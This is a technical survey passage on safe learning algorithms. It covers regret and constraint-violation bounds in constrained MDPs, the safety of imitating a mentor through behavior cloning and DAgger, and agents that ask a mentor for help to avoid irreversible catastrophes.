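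Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, avoid some of the waiting by mixing the safe policy with an exploratory one from the first episode. Their algorithm, S-OPS, assumes a worst-case cost for the exploratory policy and uses the known cost of the safe one instead of estimating it again. On its first morning, the robot would follow "always slow" with probability 0.7 and otherwise choose a route at random. Even if every random choice cost 1, the expected cost would be 0.3. S-OPS keeps every episode within the budget with high probability, and its regret grows like $\sqrt{K}$ even if the rewards change arbitrarily from episode to episode. But when the gap $b-c^0$ is below 1, its regret bound contains $1/(b-c^0)^2$, a stronger dependence on the gap than OptPess-LP has.

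Stradi and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid the gap entirely. If an algorithm's total violation grows more slowly than $\sqrt{K}$, its regret in some problems must be at least of order $\sqrt{K}/\zeta$. The proof needs only one state and one constraint, so the difficulty doesn't come from planning over many steps.

### When nobody knows a safe policy

Without a known safe policy, the learner may violate the constraint in its first episode. Stradi and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Bernasconi and colleagues that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can both have sublinear regret and keep every episode safe with high probability, even when there is only one state. The realistic aim is then to keep the total violation below some fixed number, however long the learner runs.

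Liu and colleagues pursue it with a second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual. This learner knows that some policy has an expected cost of $c^0$, but not which one. It uses the price method with a tightened budget: in episode $k$ it aims for $b - \epsilon_k$ instead of $b$, where $\epsilon_k$ shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt{k}$. The price update becomes

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \left[\lambda_k + \hat{V}_c^{\pi_k} + \epsilon_k - b\right]_+$$

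where $\hat{V}_c^{\pi_k}$ is the estimated cost of the current policy. The extra term pushes the price up faster. In contrast to OptPess-LP, the cost estimates are optimistic, so all the caution is in $\epsilon_k$.

In the proof, errors in the estimates add violation that grows like $\sqrt{K}$. The sum of the tightenings, $\epsilon_1 + \dots + \epsilon_K$, also grows like $\sqrt{K}$, and the constants in $\epsilon_k$ are large enough for it to offset the added violation. The remaining violation doesn't depend on $K$, while regret is still of order $\sqrt{K}$. The algorithm also needs less computation than OptPess-LP, since each episode requires only ordinary dynamic programming.

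Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm breaks the constraint in its early episodes. They also measure total violation with the lenient sum, which lets episodes below budget offset episodes above it. Without that offset, tightening the constraint in later episodes could not cancel the early violations.

### Violations that cancel

Suppose the budget is 1 and a learner's expected cost alternates between 0.2 and 1.8. The lenient violation after any even number of episodes is zero, but after 1,000 episodes the strict violation is 500 × 0.8 = 400.

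Price-based methods are prone to exactly this behaviour, as the price update itself shows. Adding up the updates from a starting price of zero gives

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(V_c^{\pi_k} - b\right) \le \frac{\lambda_{K+1}}{\eta}$$

with equality as long as the price never hits zero. So the price is a running tally of the lenient violation, and a proof that the price stays bounded limits the lenient sum but leaves the strict one free to grow. The robot with the moving price is an example. After 15 mornings its price is 1.05 and its lenient violation is 10.5. A thousand mornings later both numbers are the same, but the strict violation has risen from 10.5 to 220.5.

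Müller and colleagues stress that the problem is in the method as well as the proofs. Under the standard updates, the average of the policies converges to the optimum, but the individual policies keep oscillating around it, and engineers see the same oscillations in practice.

OptCMDP avoids the problem because its linear programme can return the right mixture of actions directly. Efroni and colleagues bounded its strict violation by the same $\sqrt{K}$ in 2020, but left open whether a Lagrangian method that needs less computation could do as well. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gave an early answer, using a method that starts with a pre-training phase in which the learner plays only a strictly safe policy. That phase adds no violation and loses at most $H$ in reward per episode. But the method lacks the computational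 efficiency that makes Lagrangian algorithms attractive.

Müller and colleagues found the first efficient one, by damping the oscillation. They add a bonus for randomness to the policy's objective, and they shrink the price slightly at every update:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \left[(1-\eta\tau)\lambda_k + \eta\left(V_c^{\pi_k} - b\right)\right]_+$$

Here $\tau$ sets the strength of the damping, and the full algorithm also caps the Lagrange multiplier. The policy shifts probability toward better actions gradually, so the robot no longer jumps between "always fast" and "always slow". With these changes the game has a single equilibrium, and the current policy converges to it, not just the average policy.

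The damped equilibrium is slightly wrong because the multiplier $\lambda$ stops moving when the expected cost is $b + \tau\lambda$, a little over budget. With $\tau = 0.1$ the robot would settle on going fast 40% of the time, and with $\tau = 0.01$, 31%. Weaker damping reduces this error but slows convergence. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the resulting bound on strict regret and strict violation grows like $K^{0.93}$, which is barely sublinear. Ignoring constants and logarithms, halving the average violation per episode would take about 20,000 times as many episodes, compared with four times as many under a $\sqrt{K}$ bound. In small test environments, though, Müller and colleagues saw clearly sublinear strict violation from their algorithm and not from the undamped ones.

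Stradi and colleagues reduced the exponent to one half by no longer changing the penalty rate gradually. Their rate is zero if the current policy meets the constraint according to optimistic estimates, and $(H+1)/\zeta$ if it doesn't. For the robot, the higher rate is 2/0.3, or about 6.7. "Always fast" exceeds the budget by 0.7, so after the penalty it is worth 1 − 6.7 × 0.7 ≈ −3.7, compared with 0.3 for the best safe policy. Apart from estimation errors, no policy can do better than the best safe policy by exceeding the budget, so gains in some episodes can't hide losses in others. The policy still changes gradually, using a method designed for rewards that shift without warning, because the penalised reward shifts this way when the rate jumps between 0 and 6.7. The algorithm requires the value of $\zeta$ in advance.

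The 2025 paper by Stradi and colleagues also strengthens the result of OptPess-PrimalDual. Its algorithm CV-OPS first searches for a strictly safe policy. One component picks policies that reduce violation, a second identifies the most violated constraint, and the search stops once there is enough evidence that a policy is strictly safe. The learner then runs S-OPS with that policy. All the violation occurs during the search, whose length doesn't depend on $K$, so the total violation stays bounded in the strict sense too. But the bound on the search length grows like $1/\zeta^4$. If the Slater constant $\zeta$ falls from 0.3 to 0.03, that factor rises from about 120 to more than a million.

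### How many episodes it takes

Regret and violation measure the harm done along the way. An engineer who wants to know when to stop learning needs a different number: how many episodes it takes until the learner can hand over a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe reward. Liu, Li and Yang settled the question in 2026, up to logarithms, for CMDPs with finitely many states and a single cost. If the returned policy may exceed the budget by up to $\varepsilon$, the number is about

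$$\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

and if it may not exceed the budget at all,

$$\frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}$$

The first number is also the minimum for a problem with no constraint, so a constraint that tolerates small violations requires essentially no extra data. The second number is larger by a factor of $H^2/\zeta^2$. For episodes of 10 steps, this factor is 100 if the Slater constant is 1 and 10,000 if it is 0.1. With 10 states, 2 actions, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and a Slater constant of 1, that means 8 million episodes instead of 80,000, ignoring constant factors.

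The extra factor comes from the safety margin. To stay reliably within the true budget, the learner has to aim for a slightly smaller one, $b - \Delta$. It can meet the smaller budget by mixing the best safe policy with the safest policy available, giving the latter a weight of $\Delta/\zeta$. This lowers the reward by at most $H\Delta/\zeta$. To keep that loss below $\varepsilon/2$, Liu, Li and Yang set $\Delta = \zeta\varepsilon/(2H)$. The learner must then estimate its costs to within about $\Delta$, whereas $\varepsilon/2$ is accurate enough if small violations are acceptable. With $H = 10$ and $\zeta = 1$, it needs ten times the accuracy and therefore a hundred times the data.

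No algorithm can remove this factor in the worst case, because the second number matches a lower bound that holds even for a learner with a simulator that can sample any action in any state. Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, find the same gap for tasks that run forever and are scored by their long-run average reward. Under an added assumption about variance, a simulator-based learner again needs $1/\zeta^2$ times as many samples to comply exactly as to comply approximately, and their lower bounds show that this dependence is unavoidable.

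In these results, "zero violation" applies only to the policy that the learner returns, not to its behavior during learning. The algorithm of Liu, Li and Yang explores with optimistic cost estimates, so it can exceed the budget during those 8 million episodes. OptPess-LP keeps each learning episode within the budget, so its guarantee is more relevant to a robot that learns on a real street.

The returned policy is a mixture of all the policies the learner used. Before each episode, it draws one of them at random and follows it. The mixture's expected cost is within the budget, but the expected costs of some individual policies may not be. Policies below the budget offset those above it, just as episodes do in the lenient sum.

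### Budgets with no room, and worlds with too many states

Most of these algorithms assume that a strictly safe policy exists (the Slater condition). If the budget were zero, the robot would have no such policy, and both the bound for OptPess-LP and the high penalty used by Stradi and colleagues would be infinite.

A learner that tolerates some violation can do without the condition. OptCMDP requires only that some policy meets the budget, even with no room to spare. The algorithm in *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues, 2026) also achieves regret and strict violation of order $\sqrt{K}$ without the condition, as long as the costs come from a fixed distribution. Unlike OptCMDP, it also works when the costs change arbitrarily from one episode to the next, and it works without advance knowledge of which case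 applies.

In the arbitrary case the guarantees have to be weaker. The paper cites a 2009 proof by Mannor and colleagues that no learner can then achieve both sublinear violation and sublinear regret against the best policy that meets the constraints in hindsight. The new algorithm keeps the lenient violation sublinear but competes with only a fraction $\rho/(1+\rho)$ of the best unconstrained reward, where $\rho$ is the margin by which some policy can satisfy the constraints in every episode and at every step it might take. With a margin of 0.25, the fraction is one fifth. The guarantee about reward therefore requires the Slater condition again.

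Nearly all the bounds above grow with the number of states. This is a problem for a robot that sees through a camera, because it has more possible states than it could ever visit. The usual solution is to describe states by a modest number of features and learn about the features instead. In *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) prove the first sublinear bounds for a constrained learner that has to discover those features itself. Regret and violation both grow like $K^{3/4}$, regardless of the number of states. Nobody yet knows whether $\sqrt{K}$ is possible here, as it is when the features are given.

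The violation bound in that work uses the lenient sum and counts only one episode per round. In each round the learner also makes $2H$ extra runs to collect data, each ending in an action chosen uniformly at random, and none of these runs count toward regret or violation. With $H = 10$ steps per episode, the bound excludes 20 of the 21 runs in a round. For a robot among pedestrians, the random actions in those runs are the main safety concern.

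### What has to be in place beforehand

All of this theory assumes that the learner either knows the cost function from the start or sees a cost, perhaps a noisy one, for every action it took after each episode ends. If the robot can't tell whether it has knocked someone over, more trips through the crowd won't improve its estimate of the cost.

The learner must also be able to start again. The margins of error shrink with the number of visits, so the agent has to return to the same states many times, and the reset at the end of each episode lets it do so. In Heaven or Hell, the agent gets no second visit. The bounds that Wei and colleagues give for tasks without episodes don't help either, because they rely on a simulator instead of resets. Learning without resets or a simulator takes a different kind of help, which queries to a mentor can provide.

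To avoid any violation throughout learning, the learner must also be given a safe policy. Liu and colleagues relax the requirement that the learner know this policy's exact cost, but the learner still needs the policy. Stradi and colleagues consider it realistic to require one because many applications have a "do-nothing" policy that breaks no constraint. For example, a delivery robot can stay in its depot. But a car in motorway traffic can't just stop, so someone has to give it a safe way to drive before it can learn safely. A mentor's driving is an obvious candidate, if the car can copy it well enough.

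## How safe is a copy of a safe mentor?

A perfect copy of the mentor would have the same expected cost as the mentor, but behaviour cloning learns from a finite record, so its copy will sometimes act differently. Even a learner that never observes a cost can limit the resulting harm if it knows how often the copy and the mentor disagree and how large the cost could be.

### From copying errors to cost

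Suppose the copy disagrees with the mentor with probability $\varepsilon$ per step, averaged over the states the mentor visits. Testing the copy on demonstrations it did not train on gives an estimate of $\varepsilon$.

Now imagine that the mentor and the copy start an episode together and the same random events affect both. While they agree, they pass through the same states and incur the same costs. The chance that they disagree at least once in $H$ steps is at most $\varepsilon H$. After that, the copy may be in states the mentor never visited, where the test gives no information about it. If an episode's total cost lies between 0 and $R$, a disagreement can add at most $R$, so

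$$V_c^{\text{copy}} \le V_c^{\text{mentor}} + R\,\varepsilon H$$

If every step can cost up to 1, then $R = H$ and the extra cost is at most $\varepsilon H^2$. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) state the bound in this form in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, and two of them had proved it earlier. With $H = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the copy agrees with the mentor on 99.9% of steps but may incur up to 10 extra units of cost per episode. The disagreements themselves account for at most 0.1 units, and the rest comes from the states they lead to. Researchers call this compounding error.

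The bound is tight. In 100-step episodes, a copy that errs on the first step 10% of the time and otherwise matches the mentor has an average error rate of 0.001 per step. If the mentor's cost is zero and that one error makes every step of the episode cost 1, the copy's expected cost is 10. If the errors are spread evenly over the episode, the worst-case expected cost is about half that.

If the only possible harm is a single catastrophe, then $R = 1$ and the added probability is at most $\varepsilon H$, here 0.1. The second factor of $H$ disappears because a catastrophe counts only once. At that risk per episode, the chance of at least one catastrophe still passes 50% within seven episodes. To guarantee an added risk of no more than 0.001 per episode, the copy would have to match the mentor on all but one step in 100,000.

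### The mentor's slack

The bound guarantees that the copy meets an unseen budget $b$ only if

$$b - V_c^{\text{mentor}} \ge R\,\varepsilon H$$

The left side is the mentor's slack, which limits how inaccurately an imitator can copy the mentor and still be safe. A constrained learner that starts from a known safe policy relies on the same slack, which limits how much it can experiment.

With a budget of 0.3, the courier who goes fast on 10% of mornings has a slack of 0.2, so the robot's rate can be too high by up to 0.2 without breaking the budget. This courier was the worse model for reward but is the safer one to copy. The courier who goes fast on 30% of mornings has no slack, so the robot exceeds the budget whenever it overestimates the rate. The typical error in its estimate is $\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7/100}$, or about 0.046, with 100 recorded mornings, and 0.0046 with 10,000, but in both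 cases the estimate is too high about half the time. The best safe policy in a CMDP often uses its whole budget, so copying an optimal mentor often leaves no room for error.

Since an imitator can't check its mentor's slack, someone who knows the cost and the budget has to vouch for the mentor.

### Labels on the learner's own states

More recordings of a good mentor may not fix compounding error, because a good mentor rarely has to recover from anything. Ross and colleagues trained a simple controller to steer a kart in the video game Super Tux Kart. Extra laps by a human expert did not improve it, because the laps were nearly all alike and gave little help with recovering from mistakes. In Super Mario Bros., a player cloned from an expert often got stuck against obstacles, since the expert always jumped well before reaching them.

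Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects the missing examples. In its simplest form it works as follows.

1. The mentor performs the task, and the learner trains a first policy on the record.
2. The learner runs its current policy. The mentor labels each state the learner reaches with the action the mentor would have taken there, but the learner's own actions decide where it goes next.
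3. The learner adds these labelled states to all its earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
4. After repeating steps 2 and 3 for $N$ rounds, the learner keeps the policy that does best in validation.

The proof treats this as a problem in online learning, in a narrower sense of the term than before. In round $i$ a learner commits to a policy $\pi_i$, then receives a loss function $\ell_i$ and pays $\ell_i(\pi_i)$. For DAgger, $\ell_i(\pi)$ is the error of policy $\pi$ on the states that $\pi_i$ reaches. A "no-regret" algorithm keeps its average loss close to that of the best single policy in hindsight:

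$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi_i) \le \min_{\pi}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi) + \gamma_N$$

where $\gamma_N$ goes to zero as $N$ grows. Regret here compares the learner with the best policy it could have chosen, not with the mentor. Retraining on all the data so far is a known no-regret method called Follow-the-Leader, which works if the loss function is strongly convex.

On the left, $\ell_i(\pi_i)$ is the error of a policy on the states it reaches *itself*. If the average of these errors is small, at least one of the $N$ policies has a small error where it will operate, which cloning cannot guarantee. But the first term on the right need not be small. It is small only if a single policy predicts the mentor well in all the states the learner reached, which can be harder than predicting the mentor on a clean lap.

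In the kart test, DAgger produced a policy that never fell off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each.

### Mistakes the mentor could repair

A low error on the learner's own states limits its cost only if single errors are cheap. Let $u$ be the most extra cost that one wrong action can cause if the mentor takes over immediately afterwards. Replace the copy with the mentor one step at a time, starting from the end of the episode. Each replacement changes the expected cost by at most $u$ times the chance of an error at that step. Adding up the $H$ replacements gives

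$$V_c^{\text{copy}} \le V_c^{\text{mentor}} + u\,\varepsilon H$$

where $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate on the learner's own states. With $H = 100$ and an error rate of 0.001 in both settings, the bounds on extra cost are:

| Situation | Cloning | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Each step costs up to 1, and the mentor could repair an error for 1 unit | 10 | 0.1 |
| Each step costs up to 1, and errors are permanent | 10 | 10 |
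| The only cost is a single catastrophe | 0.1 | 0.1 |

DAgger has an advantage only in the first row. A car that has drifted toward the kerb can steer back, so $u$ is small. If no one can repair an error, $u$ is about as large as the remaining cost of the episode. For a catastrophe, $u$ is 1, because a mentor who takes over after the crash can't undo it.

The second step of DAgger also puts a half-trained policy in control and learns from its failures. In the kart test, the game put the kart back on the track after every fall. Wang and Kantor (2026) warn in *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* that collecting data where a policy fails puts a robot in unsafe conditions. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Physical AI* that a failed attempt may also damage an object or leave the robot unable to continue its plan.

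The cost bound applies to every policy the learner runs during training, so it also limits the harm those policies do, but only weakly. If the first cloned policy errs on 5% of its own steps, the bound on its chance of catastrophe is $1 \times 0.05 \times 100 = 5$, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

DAgger can let the mentor choose some of the actions in early rounds. In the Mario test, Ross and colleagues tried halving the mentor's share each round, and the player got slightly further than when the mentor withdrew after the first round (3,030 units of distance against 2,980). Wang and Kantor try to learn more from each correction. They shift the recorded states by about as much as the policy tends to stray, then generate paths back to the mentor's route. In simulation, this worked as well as the best noise level chosen in hindsight.

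### When the length of the task stops mattering

For years the $\varepsilon H^2$ bound was the standard argument for preferring interactive methods to cloning. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that much of the apparent gap between the two came from how researchers trained and analysed the clone.

In the older analysis, $n$ recorded episodes guarantee a per-step error of about $\log|\Pi|/n$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner chooses among. The chance of any disagreement in an episode could then be $H$ times as large. Foster and colleagues analyse a clone that maximises the probability it assigns to the mentor's recorded actions, a method already common in practice. The probability of a trajectory is a product over its steps, so this training fits whole trajectories at once. They prove that the chance of *any* disagreement in an episode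 is itself only about $\log|\Pi|/n$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the clone's expected loss relative to the mentor is at most

$$\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The theorem concerns reward, but it also covers an unseen cost, because a cost is a negative reward. Its bound doesn't depend on $H$ unless $R$ or $|\Pi|$ does. Suppose the learner chooses among a million policies and accepts a 5% chance that the guarantee fails. To keep the added probability of catastrophe below 1%, it needs about 14,000 recorded episodes, whether each lasts 100 steps or 10,000. The $\varepsilon H^2$ bound still holds for a copy with a given error rate. The new result concerns how good a copy the learner can make from a given number of recordings.

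This result requires the mentor to be deterministic and its policy to be one the learner can represent. The learner should also use the same parameters at every step, because with a separate policy for each step $\log|\Pi|$ grows with $H$. If no available policy matches the mentor exactly, the dependence on horizon can return. If the mentor acts at random, like the couriers, the loss generally shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

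Longer episodes did not noticeably increase the clone's loss in experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. They did increase it on a task of closing brackets in the right order, and Foster and colleagues attribute this to the more complex policy that longer sequences require.

They also prove that querying the mentor cannot improve on this in general. When each step earns up to 1, there are problems with two states and two actions where every learner loses at least on the order of $H/n$, even if it can query the mentor on the states it reaches and every error is easy to repair.

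### Continuous actions

Counting disagreements makes sense when the mentor chooses between two routes, but a copied steering angle almost never matches the mentor's exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple case in which a learner can estimate the mentor's action to within about $1/n$ and still have a disagreement rate of 1. The bound $\varepsilon H^2$ is then $H^2$, which is more than the largest possible cost.

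An alternative is to measure how far the copy's actions are from the mentor's. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that small deviations can do harm even in a stable system, where the effects of a disturbance die out quickly. They construct systems that are stable both when left alone and under the mentor's control, yet any smooth, deterministic copy can have an execution error over $H$ steps that grows like $1.05^H$ times the achievable error on the mentor's states, up to a cap. Over 100 steps that is a factor of about 130. The mentor's cost in these systems is zero. The result covers every method that learns only from recordings, even one that knows the cost function.

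A simplified version shows the mechanism. Let $x$ be the distance from a safe path, with

$$x_{t+1} = \pm 1.05\,x_t + u_t$$

where $u_t$ is the agent's action and the learner doesn't know whether the sign is plus or minus. The mentor stays at $x = 0$, so its recordings never reveal the sign. Near zero, a smooth copy reacts to a drift roughly in proportion, $u_t = kx_t$, and each step multiplies the drift by $k + 1.05$ or $k - 1.05$. Whatever $k$ is, one of these has a size of at least 1.05. In that case a drift of 0.01 becomes at least 1.3 after 100 steps. The full proof uses a two-dimensional system that would settle down by itself if the copy did nothing.

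If the system may be unstable when left alone, the error can grow like $2^H$, and no offline learner can avoid this, however complex its policy.

A learner that knew how the system responds could restrict itself to policies that keep the system stable. A mentor can also help by visiting a wide enough range of states. The error of a smooth clone then grows only about linearly with $H$, provided the mentor is steady and the training error is small. Small random disturbances to the mentor's actions can spread out the states it visits.

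In simulations of the stable but difficult system, the clone's cost in execution rose during training while its error on held-out demonstrations fell. An engineer who relied on the held-out error would have thought the policy was getting safer. Random actions did better than every learned policy, though predicting several actions at a time and executing them without feedback helped. The worst case may not be typical, since the walking robot in Foster and colleagues' experiments also had continuous actions and showed no such growth.

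### When interactive labels beat recordings

Several papers from 2024 to 2026 drop one of the assumptions that favour cloning and prove that, under certain conditions, labels on the learner's own states help.

One assumption is that the mentor never slips. Suppose instead that the mentor intends the right action but takes a random one with probability $\eta$ at each step, and the learner wants to match the intended behaviour. With $\eta = 0.1$, only about one 100-step recording in 38,000 contains no slip. If a slip takes the mentor off the intended path for good, recordings hardly ever show the later part of that path. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, prove that the number of $H$-step recordings an offline learner needs can grow like $(1-\eta)^{-H}$, even if it knows the exact distribution of the slips. A learner that acts for itself and asks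 the mentor for labels along the way needs a number of rounds that grows only polynomially with $H$, because it doesn't have to repeat the mentor's slips and so can get further along the path and ask for labels there.

They tested this with a small language model that learned to add 31 numbers modulo 7, step by step, from a teacher with a 20% chance of error at each step. Their interactive method reached perfect accuracy, while cloning and two standard interactive methods learned nothing. The standard methods sampled the learner's actions at random, whereas the new method always took the most likely action. If harm comes from a mentor's occasional mistakes, a learner trained this way could end up safer than the mentor.

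Another assumption is that the learner can represent the mentor's policy. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) study learners that may be too simple to do this but can represent the mentor's value function, which gives the expected future reward after each action. With queries, their algorithm OVI learns to get nearly as much reward as the mentor. They prove that without queries, the number of recordings the learner needs can grow with the number of states.

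However, OVI is poorly suited to hidden costs. In one test, its reward approached the mentor's, but its trajectories became no more similar to the mentor's. A learner that matches only the mentor's reward may do so in a way the mentor would have considered dangerous. The guarantee covers a hidden cost only if the learner's set of candidate value functions also includes the mentor's value function for that cost.

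*Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) measures the mentor's effort by the number of labelled states instead of the number of episodes. If a query takes $C$ times as much effort as one recorded step, the paper's interactive method has the better guarantee when $C$ is well below $R/u$. For an episode of 100 steps, each with a loss of up to 1, where errors can be repaired for 1 unit of loss, $R/u$ is 100, so the interactive method can keep its advantage even when a query takes far more effort than a recorded step. For a single catastrophe, $R/u$ is 1, and the advantage disappears because a query takes at least as much effort as a recorded step.

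Li and Zhang also give an example in which neither recordings of the mentor nor queries to it are enough alone. The mentor walks along the edge of a cliff, where any wrong step is fatal, and now and then moves onto a safe slope. A wrong step on the slope leads to a rest area, and a learner that doesn't know the way out stays there for the rest of the episode. The mentor never enters the rest area, so a clone has no example of how to leave it. A learner that starts with only queries keeps falling off the cliff before it has seen much of the edge. The solution is to learn the edge from recordings and then use a few queries in the rest area.

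In the simulation, 3,200 recorded steps covered the 200 edge states well enough for this to work. With only 200 recorded steps, the learner had to explore those states by itself. Querying the mentor could not protect it there, because in this protocol, as in DAgger, the mentor labels a state only after the learner has acted in it.

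## Asking a mentor for help when errors cannot be undone

In DAgger, the mentor labels a state only after the learner has acted in it, which is too late if the action was fatal. An agent that asks before it acts avoids this problem. One question is enough in Heaven or Hell, but most agents keep meeting new situations, and a mentor who has to answer a question at every step might as well do the task themselves. The agent therefore needs a rule for deciding when it can act without asking.

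Plaut and colleagues developed a theory of such rules in two papers. The first, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, covers safety alone, and *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* adds reward. In both, the agent gets no resets and observes no rewards or costs. At each step it sees the current state, decides whether to query the mentor, and then acts. If it queries, it sees the mentor's action before choosing its own. The agent must do nearly as well as the mentor, and the share of steps on which it queries must fall to zero.

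### Surviving every step

Let $\mu_t(s,a)$ be the probability that the agent gets through step $t$ without a catastrophe if it takes action $a$ in state $s$, given that it has survived so far. Its chance of surviving all $T$ steps is the product of these probabilities. With $\pi^m$ for the mentor's policy, the regret is

$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(s_t, \pi^m(s_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(s_t, a_t)$$

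The mentor's policy gives exactly one action for each state, so the theory does not cover a courier who chooses routes at random.

The agent never observes $\mu_t$, so its behaviour can't depend on it. The same run therefore satisfies the guarantee for every $\mu$ that meets the theory's assumptions, whether $\mu$ describes collisions, fires or a hazard nobody has thought of.

An agent with sublinear regret can still be almost certain to fail. Suppose it adds a risk of failure of $1/\sqrt{T}$ at each of $T$ steps. Over a million steps, the added risk is only 0.001 per step, but the chance of surviving them all is about $e^{-1000}$. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the *total* regret to go to zero as $T$ grows.

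The total risk has to shrink as the planned length $T$ grows, so an agent that will run for a million steps must be more careful from its first step than one that will run for a thousand. Within a single run, the total can't shrink, because it includes all the risk already taken.

The mentor's quality limits how strong the guarantee can be. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if nobody can provide a mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application.

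### When old advice still applies

Suppose the courier now follows a fixed rule of taking the fast route if the crowd's density, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, is below 0.3. Injuring a pedestrian counts as a catastrophe. The robot doesn't know this threshold and will rarely see the same density twice, so it has to apply advice about one density to other densities.

The assumption that lets it do so is local generalization. For some constant $L$ and all states $s$ and $s'$,

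$$\left|\mu_t(s, \pi^m(s)) - \mu_t(s, \pi^m(s'))\right| \le L\,\lVert s - s'\rVert$$

The left side compares two actions the agent could take in the present state, the mentor's action for that state and the mentor's action for a different state. If the two actions are the same, the left side is zero, so the assumption only restricts cases where the mentor would act differently in the two states. The courier goes slow at a density of 0.31 but fast just below 0.3, so going fast at 0.31 can add at most about $0.01L$ of risk.

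Wherever the mentor switches from one action to another, both actions must be almost equally safe. This holds if the mentor always takes the safest action and the risk of each action changes gradually with the state. It fails if safety drops suddenly. For example, a footbridge may hold a 50 kg robot but collapse under a 51 kg one, so advice for the lighter robot could destroy the heavier one.

Plaut and colleagues discuss a medical version, in which the risk of cancer jumps once a spot on an X-ray is larger than 3 mm. They answer that a good encoding would place a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot far apart, because a doctor would not regard them as similar. The agent needs to know only the distance from the present state to the nearest relevant earlier one, not the encoding or $L$. The difficulty then becomes measuring distance well, since a measure that puts the two spots close together would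 make the agent confident when it should ask for help.

Some such assumption is necessary. If every departure from the mentor's action were fatal, the agent would have to avoid every mistake. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, no agent can do this with few queries, even if the mentor's policy is otherwise easy to learn.

### Many tiny risks

Local generalization limits the harm from individual mistakes, but an agent that rarely asks for help can still fail almost completely. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, the worst-case regret goes to 1 if the number of queries grows more slowly than $T$. In that worst case, the agent is almost certain not to survive, even though the mentor is certain to.

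The construction divides the range of states from 0 to 1 into many equal sections. In each section, a coin toss decides which of two actions is perfectly safe. The other action is slightly risky in the middle of the section and harmless at its edges. Because both actions are safe at the edges, the safe action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization, and a query in one section gives no information about the others.

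With $L = 1$, a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 queries, a wrong action adds a risk of at most 1 in 20,000, and 1 in 40,000 on average. But there are at least 9,000 sections the agent never asks about. It can only guess there, so it is wrong on about 450,000 steps. Its chance of surviving all of them is about $e^{-11.25}$, or 1 in 77,000.

The argument depends on the choice of 10,000 sections. With a million, each mistake would do so little harm that the agent would still have a reasonable chance after a million of them. With fewer than 1,000, the agent could ask about every section. The proof uses more sections than queries but fewer sections than steps, which is always possible if queries are sublinear. The agent fails even if it knows $L$ and every future state in advance.

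### Mentors that an agent can learn

The construction relies on a mentor whose choices follow no pattern. To rule out such mentors, the theory assumes that the agent knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's policy, and that this class is not too flexible.

The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is one measure of a class's flexibility. With two actions, it is the size of the largest set of states on which the policies in the class can produce every combination of actions. For example, the class of rules that go fast below some density and slow above it has VC dimension 1. At any single density, some of these rules go fast and others go slow, but no rule goes slow at one density and fast at a higher one. The coin tosses in the construction above can produce any pattern across 10,000 sections, so the VC dimension there is 10,000.

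The Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure, is the number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best possible learner when at least one policy in the class is always right. This number is infinite for the density rules. If the robot knows that the courier goes fast at 0.2 and slow at 0.4, the opponent can present a density of 0.3, wait for the robot's guess and declare it wrong. The opponent can then do the same in the half of the interval that is still uncertain, and so on forever.

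The theory uses smoothness to express the idea that an ordinary crowd doesn't choose its density to fool a robot. Smoothness means that no set of states may be more than $1/\sigma$ times as likely as it is under a fixed baseline distribution. With a uniform baseline and $\sigma = 0.1$, an uncertain gap of width 0.01 can come up at most 10% of the time, and the limit falls as the gap narrows. Plaut and colleagues prove their positive results when the class has finite VC dimension and the states are smooth, or when the class has finite Littlestone dimension and an opponent can choose the states freely.

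Smoothness restricts the environment by requiring the next state to be partly unpredictable. If a state follows with certainty from the last state and action, its baseline probability must be at least $\sigma$, and at most $1/\sigma$ states can have a probability that large. A fully predictable environment with $\sigma = 0.1$ could therefore lead the agent to at most ten states. The earlier paper leaves open whether classes with finite VC dimension are learnable in general when states are chosen freely, although some of them are.

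### When the agent asks

The algorithm combines a default learner that predicts the mentor's action with a test of whether the current state is familiar. At each step, it works as follows:

1. The default learner proposes an action.
2. The agent goes through a list of earlier states in which it asked for help. It considers only those where the mentor took the proposed action, and finds the one closest to the present state.
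3. If that state is more than a distance $\varepsilon$ away, or if there is none, the agent queries the mentor and takes the mentor's action. It adds the present state and the answer to its list.
4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

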